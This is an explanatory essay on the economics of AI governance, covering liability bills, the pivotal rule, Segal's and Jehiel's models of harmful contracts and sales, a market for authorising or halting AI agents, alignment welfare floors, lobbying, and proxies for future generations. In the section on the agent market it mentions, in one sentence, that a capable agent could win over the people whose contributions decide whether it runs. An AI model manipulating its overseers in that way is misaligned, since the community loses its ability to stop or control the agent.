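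Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is more directly relevant to bystanders because it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers the draft alongside a separate Senate plan for catastrophic risks. If suing were easier, a larger share of victims would win, so developers would take more of the harm they cause into account. But a developer with $10 million still could not pay for $100 million of harm.

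Other drafts would impose a duty of care. The Trump America AI Act, for example, would require developers and the companies that deploy their systems to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). If a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, the duty can influence even a firm with few assets. Suppose a precaution costs $80,000 and halves the 1% risk. A firm that is liable for all harm would save only $50,000 in expected damages, so it does not take the precaution. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, the firm saves the full $100,000 in expected damages, so it takes it. Under this rule, the victims of a careful firm get no compensation, and courts have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology.

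*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to stop unsafe models. Blocking a release works even if the developer could not pay for the damage the model would cause. The draft would also override state AI laws, so people protected by stricter state laws could lose that protection.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) appears to do the opposite by shielding developers of the most advanced models from liability for the gravest harms if they meet certain safety requirements. A developer could satisfy these by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Such a shield works much like a duty of care if the requirements are strict. But a developer that can meet them cheaply has little reason to do more, and outsiders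 bear whatever harm remains.

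## Setting rules when the people affected are absent or their losses unknown

A government that wants to tax each hasty release by the hospital's loss has to know the size of that loss. The hospital knows it best but will exaggerate if a bigger figure brings more protection, and the developer will understate it. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people reveal what only they know and still agree to take part. United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* repeats a common description of the field as "reverse game theory", because the designer starts from the outcome and works back to the rules.

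The article applies the method of dividing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. A developer discloses its model's risks and proposes tests, and the regulator picks the strictest. According to the article, this should make honesty the developer's best choice. But the comparison is loose, because a developer can leave out the one test that would expose a flaw, while someone cutting a cake can't hide a slice. The method also includes only the developer and the regulator, so people who might be harmed have no way to report anything.

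A rule is incentive compatible if each person does best by reporting truthfully. The weaker version requires this only when everyone else is truthful too, while the stronger version, which economists call strategyproofness, requires it whatever the others report.

### A release decision with three reports

Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a model, two outsiders would lose 6 and 7, and each knows only its own figure. Under the pivotal rule, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, all three report their gain or loss, and the developer may release the model only if the sum is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the government an amount equal to the others' combined net loss from that change.

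| | Sum of the other two reports | Decision without this report | Decision with all three | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | −13 | No release | No release | 0 |
| First outsider | +3 | Release | No release | 3 |
| Second outsider | +4 | Release | No release | 4 |

The sum is −3, so the developer does not release the model. The first outsider pays 3 and avoids a loss of 6. It would still pay 3 if it claimed a loss of 60, because its payment depends only on what the others report. If it claimed a loss of 2, the sum would be +1, the developer would release the model, and the outsider would lose 6. The developer can't gain by lying either. It could force the release by claiming a gain of 14, but it would then pay 13 for a release worth 10 to it.

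The rule is strategyproof against one liar but not against two working together. If two outsiders who would each lose 1 both claimed a loss of 11, they would block the release. Neither would pay, because either claim would be enough to block it without the other. Everyone together would forgo a net gain of 8.

### Who is missing, and who pays

If the second outsider is left out, the two remaining reports add up to +4, so the developer releases the model, pays the government 6 for the loss it imposes on the first outsider, and keeps 4. The missing outsider loses 7, and the total for everyone is −3. Both reports were true, and the government could not have detected the mistake from them. Any missing loss above 4 would make the release a mistake.

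The rule has a second fault, even when everyone reports. The outsiders pay a total of 7 to avoid a harm they never agreed to, and the government keeps the money. By charging each outsider for the difference its report makes, the rule treats the developer as free to release the model unless someone objects.

We can instead assume that the developer has no right to release without taking everyone else's losses into account. If there is no release, nobody pays. If there is one, the developer pays the outsiders' reported losses, and each outsider receives the net gain that the other two parties report. Reporting truthfully is still the best strategy, and with losses of 6 and 7 the decision is still no release, but now the outsiders pay nothing.

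This version costs public money when a release is worthwhile. With losses of 2 and 3, the developer would pay 5 and the outsiders would receive 7 and 8, so the government would have to add 10. Paying each outsider only the loss it reports would be cheaper, but the first outsider could then report a loss of 6 instead of 2 and collect 6, and the model would still be released. Protecting the outsiders' starting right, getting honest reports and balancing the budget therefore conflict with one another.

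The balance between the two faults depends on how many people share the loss. If seven million people shared the second outsider's loss, no single report could change the decision and none of them would have to pay. But they would have little reason to spend an evening filling in the form, so most of the loss of 7 would probably go unreported.

### Selling something that harms those who do not buy it

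The first outsider takes part in the original rule because paying 3 is better than losing 6. This satisfies the participation constraint only because staying out doesn't keep the outsider safe. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) work out how a seller can use the threat of harm to those who stay out.

Their opening example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would buy them. Ukraine agreed to dismantle them and in 1994 received $900 million in American aid, including $350 million towards the dismantling. Russia is thought to have cancelled debts of about $900 million as well.

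In a simple example of the model, a company has an AI hacking tool that it can sell to only one of three rival states. The tool is worth 5 to the buyer and harms each of the other two by 4, so a sale would leave the three states worse off by 3 in total. In an ordinary auction, each state would bid up to 9, because winning brings it 5 and avoids the loss of 4 it would suffer if a rival won.

The company can do better by selling to no one. It asks each state for just under 4 and announces that it will give the tool to a rival of any state that refuses. A state that refuses would lose 4, so all three pay, and the company earns almost 12 and keeps the tool. Jehiel and colleagues prove that this is the seller's best plan whenever each possible buyer would do more harm to the others than the item is worth to that buyer.

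The states avoid the harm but are hardly better off, since each pays about as much as it would have lost. If all three refused together, they would lose nothing, but any one of them could then gain by buying the tool cheaply, so the boycott is unstable. The plan also works only if people believe the seller's threats and promises. In *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006), the seller may physically destroy an unsold item. That would be hard to imitate with a model, because a buyer can't easily check that the company has deleted every copy.

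The profit-seeking company makes the right decision provided that everyone who would be harmed is included in the bargaining and able to pay. If the tool's value rises to 9, a sale is worth 1 to the three states together, so the company sells. But if a fourth state that nobody approached loses 2 from the sale, the total for all four states is −1. Had the company included that state, it could have charged it 2 as well, earning 14 by not selling instead of 13 by selling.

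All this assumes that the seller knows how much harm each buyer would do. Jehiel and colleagues also study the case where only the buyer knows this and how much it values the item. Incentive compatibility then prevents the seller from using buyers' reports of harm. What a buyer will pay depends only on its own gain, so a dangerous buyer can always pass as a harmless one that values the item equally. The seller has to use the average harm instead.

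In their example, there are two buyers, and each buyer's value for the item and the harm it would do the other by getting it are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller does best by selling to the buyer with the higher value, but only if that value is above 3/4. Without the harm, the threshold would be 1/2. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the item pays 3/8, because taking part lowers the rival's chance of getting it from 1 to 1/4, which reduces the buyer's average harm from 1/2 to 1/8.

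The plan can allow sales that do more harm than good and block worthwhile ones. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 and would cause harm of 0.95 may get it, while a buyer who values it at 0.7 and would cause harm of 0.1 never does. This is a problem for AI regulation because the developer, who is in the position of the dangerous buyer, often knows the most about a model's dangers. A rule that relies on what the developer says about harm to strangers needs a later check that can cost the developer money.

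### Contracts that hurt those who refuse to sign

Most developers make separate offers to many people, as when they license archives for training, rather than run auctions. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies one party that makes offers to many others, where the contracts some sign may affect the rest.

Three publishers each have an archive worth 3 to a developer. Every archive the developer licenses makes its chatbot a better substitute for the publishers' websites, which costs each publisher 2, whether or not that publisher has signed a licence. Each licence therefore adds 3 in value for the developer and costs the publishers 6 in total, so the four parties together would do best with no licences.

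The developer offers each publisher slightly more than 2. Signing adds 2 to a publisher's own losses, so each publisher is better off signing regardless of what the others do, and all three sign. The developer makes almost 3, while each publisher loses 6 and gets back about 2. The total is −9, even though every contract was voluntary.

Segal traces the problem to the harm that contracts do to publishers who refuse them. The developer only has to leave a publisher as well off as it would be without a contract, and each contract with another publisher makes being without one worse. If contracts did not harm those who refuse, the developer's most profitable offers would also be the best for the group. When contracts do harm them, and the group's total payoff depends only on the number of contracts, the developer never signs fewer than would be best for the group and may sign more.

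A developer that could make its offers depend on one another could instead demand 4 from each publisher for licensing nothing, and threaten to license the other two archives if one refused. It would license no archives and collect almost 12, much like the company with the hacking tool. Segal shows that this breaks down in large groups if a few replies go astray. If 1% of 10,000 publishers never open the letter, about a hundred will always fail to answer, so one more refusal makes no difference, the threat is empty, and the developer again signs too many contracts.

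These totals cover only the people who get an offer. Segal notes that when contracts affect others, such as consumers, his notion of efficiency "does not have a normative appeal". If readers gained 4 from each archive the developer licensed, each licence would have a net value of 1, and signing all three would be best after all.

### A market for running an agent and a market for stopping it

Two proposals from August 2026 try to write the people affected into the rules for AI systems. The first is for AI agents that are already in use. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, divide time into periods and give each verified member of a community an allowance of a special currency. Before each period, members who want the agent to run put currency into an authorisation market, and members who want it stopped put currency into a halt market. The strength of each side is

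strength = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one person's contribution. The square roots make many small contributions count for more than one large one.

The agent may start only if it is within a safety limit that the market can't change, support reaches a minimum level, and support exceeds opposition by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough to keep it running. The agent gets a computing budget that grows with its net support up to a ceiling, and in the proposed design the chips stop when the budget runs out.

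In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. Support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and opposition is 36, so the agent runs. Chandra and colleagues present this as a strength, because wealth alone can't decide the outcome. But if the contributions reflect what people stand to gain or lose, the supporters gain 20 in total and the objector loses 36. If nine people had shared that loss and contributed 4 each, opposition would have been (9 × 2)² = 324 and the agent would not have run. The formula therefore gives a single hospital facing a large loss less protection than a large group whose members each lose a little.

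The treatment of the losing side makes this worse. If the agent doesn't run, everyone gets their contribution back, plus a bonus for contributing early. If it does run, both sides' contributions fund its computing and oversight, so objectors suffer the harm and also help to pay for it. The developer posts a bond, which goes to harmed objectors if a later inquiry confirms the harm. Only objectors can claim, and the amount doesn't depend on how much they contributed.

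An objector who expects to lose should therefore contribute only a token sum, which is enough to qualify for compensation. If every objector reasons this way, opposition will look weaker than it is. Chandra and colleagues prove that nobody does better by backing the side against their own interest, which is a limited form of incentive compatibility. Their theorem about which agents get authorised also assumes that objectors will contribute up to roughly what they stand to lose.

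A developer whose agent stays within its authorised limits owes no more than the bond. If the bond is 20 and the harm is 50, the victims bear at least 30, and a victim who never objected gets nothing from the bond.

According to the paper, the scheme suits agents with a definite community, reversible effects and verifiable results, such as one that allocates power on a city's grid, but not general chatbots or weapons. A capable agent could win over the people whose contributions decide whether it runs, a problem the paper leaves unsolved. The community also has to settle whose preferences count before the first market opens.

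### A floor for each participant and a cap on the harm one may do

The second proposal applies earlier, when developers train a model on what people say they prefer. Developers usually pool the judgements of many annotators, which can leave some people badly served. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each participant's welfare against a model that chooses at random between two options, and then look for the model with the highest total. They consider two limits on that search:

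- A welfare floor rules out any model that leaves a participant below a set level.
- A cap on externalities rules out any model that leaves everyone except a given participant more than a set amount worse off, as a group, than under some reference model.

In a small example of what the limits do, a model must repeatedly choose between options A and B. Compared with choosing at random, always choosing A would change three participants' outcomes by +5, +4 and −6.

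| Rule | How often the model chooses A | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 5 | 4 | −6 | 3 |
| Highest total with a floor of −3 | 75% | 2.5 | 2 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap limits how much participants can lose. If the model always chose A, the second and third participants would lose 2 between them, and that choice would have the highest total only because the first participant strongly prefers it. If we cap their combined loss at 1, the model chooses A 75% of the time, the same result here as with the floor of −3.

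Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Without a floor, some people ended up worse off than under a random model, whether the researchers maximised total welfare or imitated the usual training method. The floors removed those losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences.

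A floor protects people based on the losses they report, so it does not stop them from misreporting. If the third participant claims a loss of 12 instead of 6, option B has the higher reported total. With a floor of −3 for everyone, the model chooses B 80% of the time, and the third participant actually gains 3.6 instead of losing 3.

The same paper studies rules that are strategyproof without payments. One is random dictatorship, which picks a participant by lot and does what that person prefers. Nobody can gain by lying, but the strength of a preference no longer matters. If nine people gain 1 each from a release and a tenth loses 50, the release goes ahead nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such a rule can be almost as large as the whole achievable gain, and that the worst cases arise when a few people have a strong preference and most others mildly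 prefer the opposite. A bystander outnumbered by contented users is in that position. The pivotal rule accounts for the size of the bystander's loss, but it makes the bystander pay.

The floor and the cap cover only participants. If a fourth person would lose 4 when the model always chooses A, the total for A becomes −1, so B is better. If nobody collects her preferences, the model with a floor of −3 still chooses A 75% of the time and she loses 2. The paper leaves open who should set the floors, and acknowledges that whoever sets them gains power.

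### People whom no rule can question

Incentive compatibility gives people a reason to report what they believe, which doesn't help if their beliefs are wrong. If the second outsider in the release example thinks it will lose 1, it honestly reports 1, the sum is +3, and the developer releases the model, but the outsider loses 7. Services Australia, unaware of the weakness in its Medicare portal, would have reported a loss of zero even if the rewards for honesty had been larger.

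Other people sometimes know what a rule-maker doesn't. Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, asks when an organiser can question people's acquaintances, without paying anyone, to find who would make the best use of something. A rule that works whatever people believe about one another exists only if at least two people know how well everyone would use it, so that the organiser can compare their answers. In Makihara's model, everyone also shares in the benefit when the right person is chosen, which gives them some reason to be truthful. Neighbours of a firm that harms strangers may have no such reason, and there are unlikely to be two people who know every potential victim of a software flaw.

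Another way to deal with unknown losses is to wait for the harm and then charge the developer, as the bond in the agent market does. Chandra and colleagues say this part of their scheme doesn't apply where harm is "diffuse, delayed, or contested". Much of the harm to outsiders fits that description.

None of these rules works for people who are not yet born. They can't report a loss or put currency into a halt market, and a participation constraint doesn't protect someone who can neither join nor refuse. If the second outsider is a future generation, leaving its report blank has the same effect as entering zero. Someone alive today, whether a legislator, an appointed proxy or the modeller, has to enter a figure for it, and any figure above 4 stops the release.

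## Checking who speaks for the people left out

Modellers who leave the public out often say the regulator represents everyone else, which a reader can check by looking at the regulator's payoff. In the game by Alalawi and colleagues, that payoff doesn't include injuries to anyone, so harm to a bystander never affects what the regulator does. Other models assume a regulator who wants whatever is best for everyone. That is an official's duty, but whether officials carry it out depends partly on who puts pressure on them, and the group with the largest total losses often applies the least pressure.

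### Why large groups stay silent

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson attributed this silence to how people pay for shared benefits. A safety rule protects everyone it covers, including those who did nothing to win it, so each person would rather let others pay for the campaign.

Suppose a campaign for a rule costs $1 million, and the rule is worth $100 million, split equally among its supporters. If the supporters are two companies, each gains $50 million and would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. If they are a million households, each gains $100. No household would pay $1 million, and a $5 donation barely changes the chance of success, so the campaign may never start, even though the rule is worth a hundred times what the campaign costs.

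In Olson's account, a member will pay for the whole effort alone if their share of the group's total gain is larger than the cost divided by that total, which is 1% here. One large member can therefore be enough. A hospital chain that bears 2% of the losses would gain $2 million from the campaign, so the chain would run it, and small clinics would benefit without paying.

Oliver (2014) doubts that size is the real obstacle, because larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. A campaign for a rule costs about the same however many people the rule protects. If one person in 100,000 cares enough to fund it alone, a group of 10,000 probably has no such person, while a group of a million has about ten. Large groups can therefore succeed if someone in them knows about the loss and has money to spend.

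### What a lobby is worth

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, worked out how much organising is worth. In their model, industry groups offer politicians contributions in return for trade policies, and the government chooses the policy that gives it the highest score:

score = contributions + a × (the public's total welfare)

The number a is how much politicians value a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. An organised group offers an extra dollar for every extra dollar a policy is worth to it. Its gains therefore enter the score twice, once as contributions and once, multiplied by a, as part of public welfare. Other people's gains enter only the second way. It follows from an equation in Grossman and Helpman (1995), *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, that the government acts as if it were maximising

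(1 + a) × (gains of organised people) + a × (gains of everyone else)

If a is 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so a dollar counts three times as much when it goes to someone with a lobby.

Suppose the government is considering a rule that requires companies A and B to develop carefully. Without the rule, the companies gain 4 between them and the hospital loses 10. If only the companies have a lobby and a is 0.5, the government calculates 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 in favour of haste. It therefore rejects the rule, even though it knows the hospital's loss exactly and includes it in the sum. The government would adopt the rule only if a were above 2/3. At that point the hospital's weight relative to the companies', a ÷ (1 + a), is 0.4, the same weight at which the planner's advice reversed in the first example.

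Rejecting the rule reduces public welfare by 6, which lowers the politicians' payoff by 0.5 × 6 = 3. The companies therefore need to contribute only slightly more than 3 to gain 4. If the hospital also forms a lobby, the companies can still offer at most 4, and 3 of that only makes up for the lost public welfare, so the hospital can win by contributing slightly more than 1. Grossman and Helpman note that when everyone has a lobby, the opposing groups neutralise one another and the government behaves as though it cared only about welfare. In this example, the hospital still has to pay to avoid harm.

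Public welfare in this model covers only the country's own voters. Foreign groups may try to contribute, but Grossman and Helpman say politicians often see such gifts as tainted, and the main version of the model leaves them out. So when a is 0.5, organised citizens have a weight of 1.5, other citizens 0.5, and foreigners zero. Unborn people also have a weight of zero unless present voters care about them.

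How much this matters depends on *a*. Goldberg and Maggi (1997) estimated in *Protection for Sale*, using American trade barriers in 1983, that the government gave welfare between 50 and 88 times the weight of contributions. At 50, a dollar to an organised group counts only 2% more than a dollar to anyone else, and A and B would have to contribute 300 to defeat the rule. The regulator would then come close to standing for all citizens, though still not for people abroad. But the estimate comes from trade policy in one country four decades ago. The same study implied that most voters belonged to an organised interest, which may not be true of people harmed by AI.

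Contributions are only one way to influence a government. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000) describes how lobbies also use expertise, since a group usually knows more about its own field than policymakers do. Suppose a regulator gives everyone equal weight but relies on A and B to estimate the hospital's loss, and they put it at 1 per hasty release instead of 5. The break-even value is 2, so the regulator allows haste in good faith, without any contributions from the companies.

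### When developers ask for rules

In Laufer and colleagues' fine-tuning game, a minimum safety standard for both firms can raise both firms' profits, which suggests that developers may want regulation. When developers ask for regulation, critics often treat the request as a sign of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules they are under to suit themselves.

The lobbying model shows that a rule can make outsiders safer and still suit the firms too well. With the earlier numbers, the firms like a floor of 1 best. If a unit of safety is worth 0.5 to outsiders, the best floor for everyone is 1.5. A government with a at 0.5 that hears only from the firms would choose

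1 + 0.5 × a ÷ (1 + a) = 1.17

At that floor the product is much safer than the safety level of 0.5 the firms would choose without a rule, and the firms together earn 0.49 instead of 0.375. But the government has moved only a third of the way from the firms' favourite floor to the best one. The firms' support for the rule is therefore poor evidence either for or against it.

This model also leaves out smaller rivals that might be unable to afford the rule and customers who might pay more because of it. Both groups matter in the 2026 dispute over pacing, the proposal that AI companies slow down together under government rules. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require outside testing of the strongest models and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build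 the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this waiting period to itself, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In September he had asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down, a challenge that Bolt (2026) reported with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues more bluntly that companies seeking antitrust relief so they can slow down together want to form a cartel.

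Sacks also objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold he expects will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Some supporters of regulation also worry about who is writing it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

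The companies have a reasonable answer to Sacks's question. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down alone loses customers and hardly reduces the danger, because its rivals keep releasing systems. A law would bind them all. But members of a cartel are in a prisoner's dilemma too. Each wants all of them to sell less at a higher price, and each gains by secretly selling more. A request for a binding rule is therefore consistent with either concern about the danger or a wish to limit competition. Anthropic's 14-day limit is some evidence of sincerity, since it slows down nobody else, but it is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants for everyone.

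A safety rule differs from a cartel in its effect on people outside the companies. Suppose pacing raises the companies' joint profit by 2, while customers lose 3 because products arrive later and cost more. If pacing spares bystanders a loss of 5, the total gain is 4. If it spares them only 0.5, the total loss is 0.5. Pacing breaks even when it spares bystanders a loss of 1, a value a modeller could calculate without deciding what Amodei or Sacks really wants. If the rule also keeps out small developers, their losses and those of their would-be customers raise the break-even value. A compute threshold that rose as training became cheaper would reduce those losses.

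### Adding a watchdog

A regulator may behave better if somebody is watching. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, who stand for journalists and other opinion leaders, to the game of users, developers and regulators. A commentator either pays to investigate or gives an uninformed recommendation, which is wrong half the time in the paper's simulations. Users can follow the recommendation or stay away from AI. Commentators investigate developers in one version of the game and regulators in the other.

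Commentators look after their own interests. A correct recommendation earns a reputational reward and a wrong one costs some reputation. If all users follow recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong guess × (reward + loss of reputation) > cost of investigating

If a guess is wrong half the time and a wrong guess brings a reputational loss of 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is better than guessing at any positive reward. If it costs 5, the reward has to exceed 9, more than twice what a user gains from a safe system in the simulations. When rewards are low, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads.

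| | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| What users find out | Whether the system is safe | Whether the regulator enforces the rules |
| What safe development needs, besides worthwhile investigations | A sale worth more than safety costs | A fine above the cost of safety, and funding above the cost of enforcement |
| What regulators then do | Nothing | Enforce the rules |

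Good reporting on developers can replace regulators, because users refuse unsafe systems on their own. Reporting on regulators keeps them working, but not if enforcement costs 5 and brings in 4 in funding. Balabanova and colleagues also gave the four roles to two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The models playing commentators investigated when the reward was high enough, and those playing regulators mostly did not enforce.

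Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator altogether. Users can pay for a good news source, which identifies a developer correctly with probability q, or use a free one that guesses. They can also adopt or refuse without reading anything. If everyone reads the good source, a safe developer sells to a share q of users and an unsafe one to 1 − q. Safety pays when

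(2q − 1) × value of a sale > cost of safety

If a sale is worth 4 to a developer and safety costs 2, a news source has to be right more than 75% of the time to make safety the more profitable choice. Even then, safety may not last, because once all developers are safe, users who adopt without reading the news do better than users who pay for it. Readers then drift away, and developers can cut corners again.

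Bystanders have no payoff in either model. When a system harms only bystanders, users in the second model have as little reason to pay for news as they had for checking a regulator's record, so the model would predict that the press does nothing for the bystanders.

That prediction is probably too pessimistic. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite an investigation by the news site Vox into contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses, although they had not harmed its customers. Companies also care what employees, investors and legislators think. A modeller can include this as a penalty for exposure. If exposure would reduce A's payoff by 10, the gain of 4 from haste is worth the risk only when the chance of exposure is below 40%. News can also inform voters, and Grossman and Helpman find that parties give more weight to public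 welfare when more voters are knowledgeable. But a journalist has to find a victim or a record of the harm first, which is impossible when the victims do not exist yet.

### Experiments on speaking for the future

Experiments have tested whether people will take less so that those who come later can have some. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the Future*, gave five people a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, every later group got nothing. Taking 10 each preserved the pool, but each person gave up 10 units that no later group could return.

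Groups almost always destroyed the pool when people chose individually how much to take, mainly because a minority took far more than the pool could sustain. Groups consistently preserved it when their five members voted and everyone took the median amount.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. If four people take 10 units and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. Suppose two-thirds of people are willing to take only 10 and the rest want 20. All five members will be willing to take only 10 in just 13% of groups, but at least three will be in 79%, which is enough to make the median vote 10. Voting also reassured people who would hold back only if others did. But it worked only when it bound everyone. If three people take 10 and two ignore the vote and take 20, the total is 70. A vote inside one country has the same weakness if a rival country can ignore it.

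Nobody in that experiment represented later groups. *Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of adding someone who did. Groups of three in Japan chose between an option that paid them about $36 and one that paid about $27. If they took the larger sum, both options shrank by $9 for the next group. In some groups, one member had to represent the later groups. Among groups without a representative, 28% chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 60% of groups with one.

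The spokesperson may have changed the groups' decisions without persuading anyone. Suppose each ordinary member has a 35% chance of favouring the sustainable option, independently of the others, and the majority decides. A group of three ordinary members then chooses it 28% of the time. If one of the three always favours it, the group chooses it 58% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. This is only one possible explanation, because the groups talked instead of simply voting, but it suggests that the effect would shrink in larger groups. On a committee of 11, the same assumptions give 15% without a spokesperson and 25% with one.

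Later tests have had mixed results. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo ran the game in Bangladesh, where rural people chose the sustainable option more often than people in the capital, Dhaka. In Dhaka, having a spokesperson had little effect. It helped more to ask all the members to imagine themselves in the next group and say what they would want from the present one before making their own choice. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, officials asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. These residents tended to favour longer-term and costlier measures than those who planned as themselves, and people in a related exercise supported a 6% rise in water charges to renew the system. These participants would help pay for a service they also used, which is easier to accept than a sacrifice made only for strangers.

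### Commissioners for future generations

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies and can review how they take account of future generations, but cannot block their decisions. A body that receives a recommendation must publish a response and explain any decision not to follow it.

The best-known case is the Welsh government's plan for a motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it. First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it in 2019, although the planning inspector had recommended it. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it's hard to tell how much difference Howe made. Her office did at least mean that someone with official standing argued for people who could not take part.

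Two countries gave such an office more power and then removed it. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 who could examine bills and delay them by asking for time to prepare an opinion. Nobody replaced the commissioner when the term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases. From 2012, a reform merged the independent office into the general ombudsman's. In a model, such a proxy is a player that another player can remove, so it may hold back to avoid removal.

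### Public panels on AI

Governments, charities and AI companies have also consulted members of the public directly through panels. Organisers usually choose people at random or to match the population, give them information and ask for recommendations.

| Panel | Who took part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 members of the public, around the first AI safety summit | Recommendations to government, companies and others |
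| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Opinions on how chatbots should behave, for Meta to consider |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 residents | A report during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council |
| OpenAI's survey on its model rules, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Changes to some of the rules |

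The effects of the Anthropic exercise are the easiest to trace. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked participants to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and received 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with those Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people.

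The three company exercises covered how a chatbot should behave but not whether a company should release one. The release decision matters more than the chatbot's behaviour to a hospital that never uses the product. Timing limited the Belgian panel, which met after negotiators had agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act.

Panels can also miss the people who are most affected. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 60 will include none of its members about 55% of the time. A panel of Americans excludes foreigners by design, although the all-affected principle would give many of them a say. Organisers can reserve places for people with a large stake, but they then have to decide who those people are.

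### Objections to proxies

People not yet born cannot vote out their proxy, and nobody can do it on their behalf. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving affected communities a formal role in governing AI, but admit that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate representatives. A proxy may also exaggerate. A commissioner who inflates the losses of people not yet born does not face the payment that the pivotal rule may impose on an outsider who lies.

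A proxy for the unborn is not accountable to them, but neither is a modeller or official who leaves the proxy out and so counts the loss as zero. A requirement to publish the proxy's estimate and reasoning would let others check whether the estimate is plausible. A legislature could also limit the proxy to a range set by independent experts, which would prevent wild exaggeration but make the choice of experts more important.

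A second objection is that consultation lets companies appear to listen without giving anything up. Designers of responsible AI tools, such as checklists, audits and software tests, rarely have the people AI affects in mind. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 of these tools and found that the creators of only 82 gave any evidence of having tried them out, sometimes just a hypothetical case study. Of those 82, 78.0% addressed developers and eight (9.8%) addressed communities that AI affects.

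Most of the eight tools help people only after a system is in use, for example by letting them check whether a developer trained a model on their writing. Just one, a "community jury" designed by Microsoft, gives them a say on whether a system is worth building. The review left out tools meant for governments, and its count of tools doesn't show how much people use them, so the count is a better measure of designers' attention than of communities' influence.

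Sahoo and Chhawacharia would give the public more power over riskier uses of AI. Low-risk uses would need only public comment, medium-risk uses would go to citizens' panels, and affected groups could veto high-risk ones. This answers the complaint about empty consultation but makes the first objection more serious, because a veto needs a legitimate holder. Advice can still have some force if the decision-maker must answer it in public, as in Wales. A model can represent that duty as a lower payoff for ignoring the proxy. If A gains 4 from haste and loses 1 through embarrassment when it ignores the proxy's advice, it will still ignore the advice.

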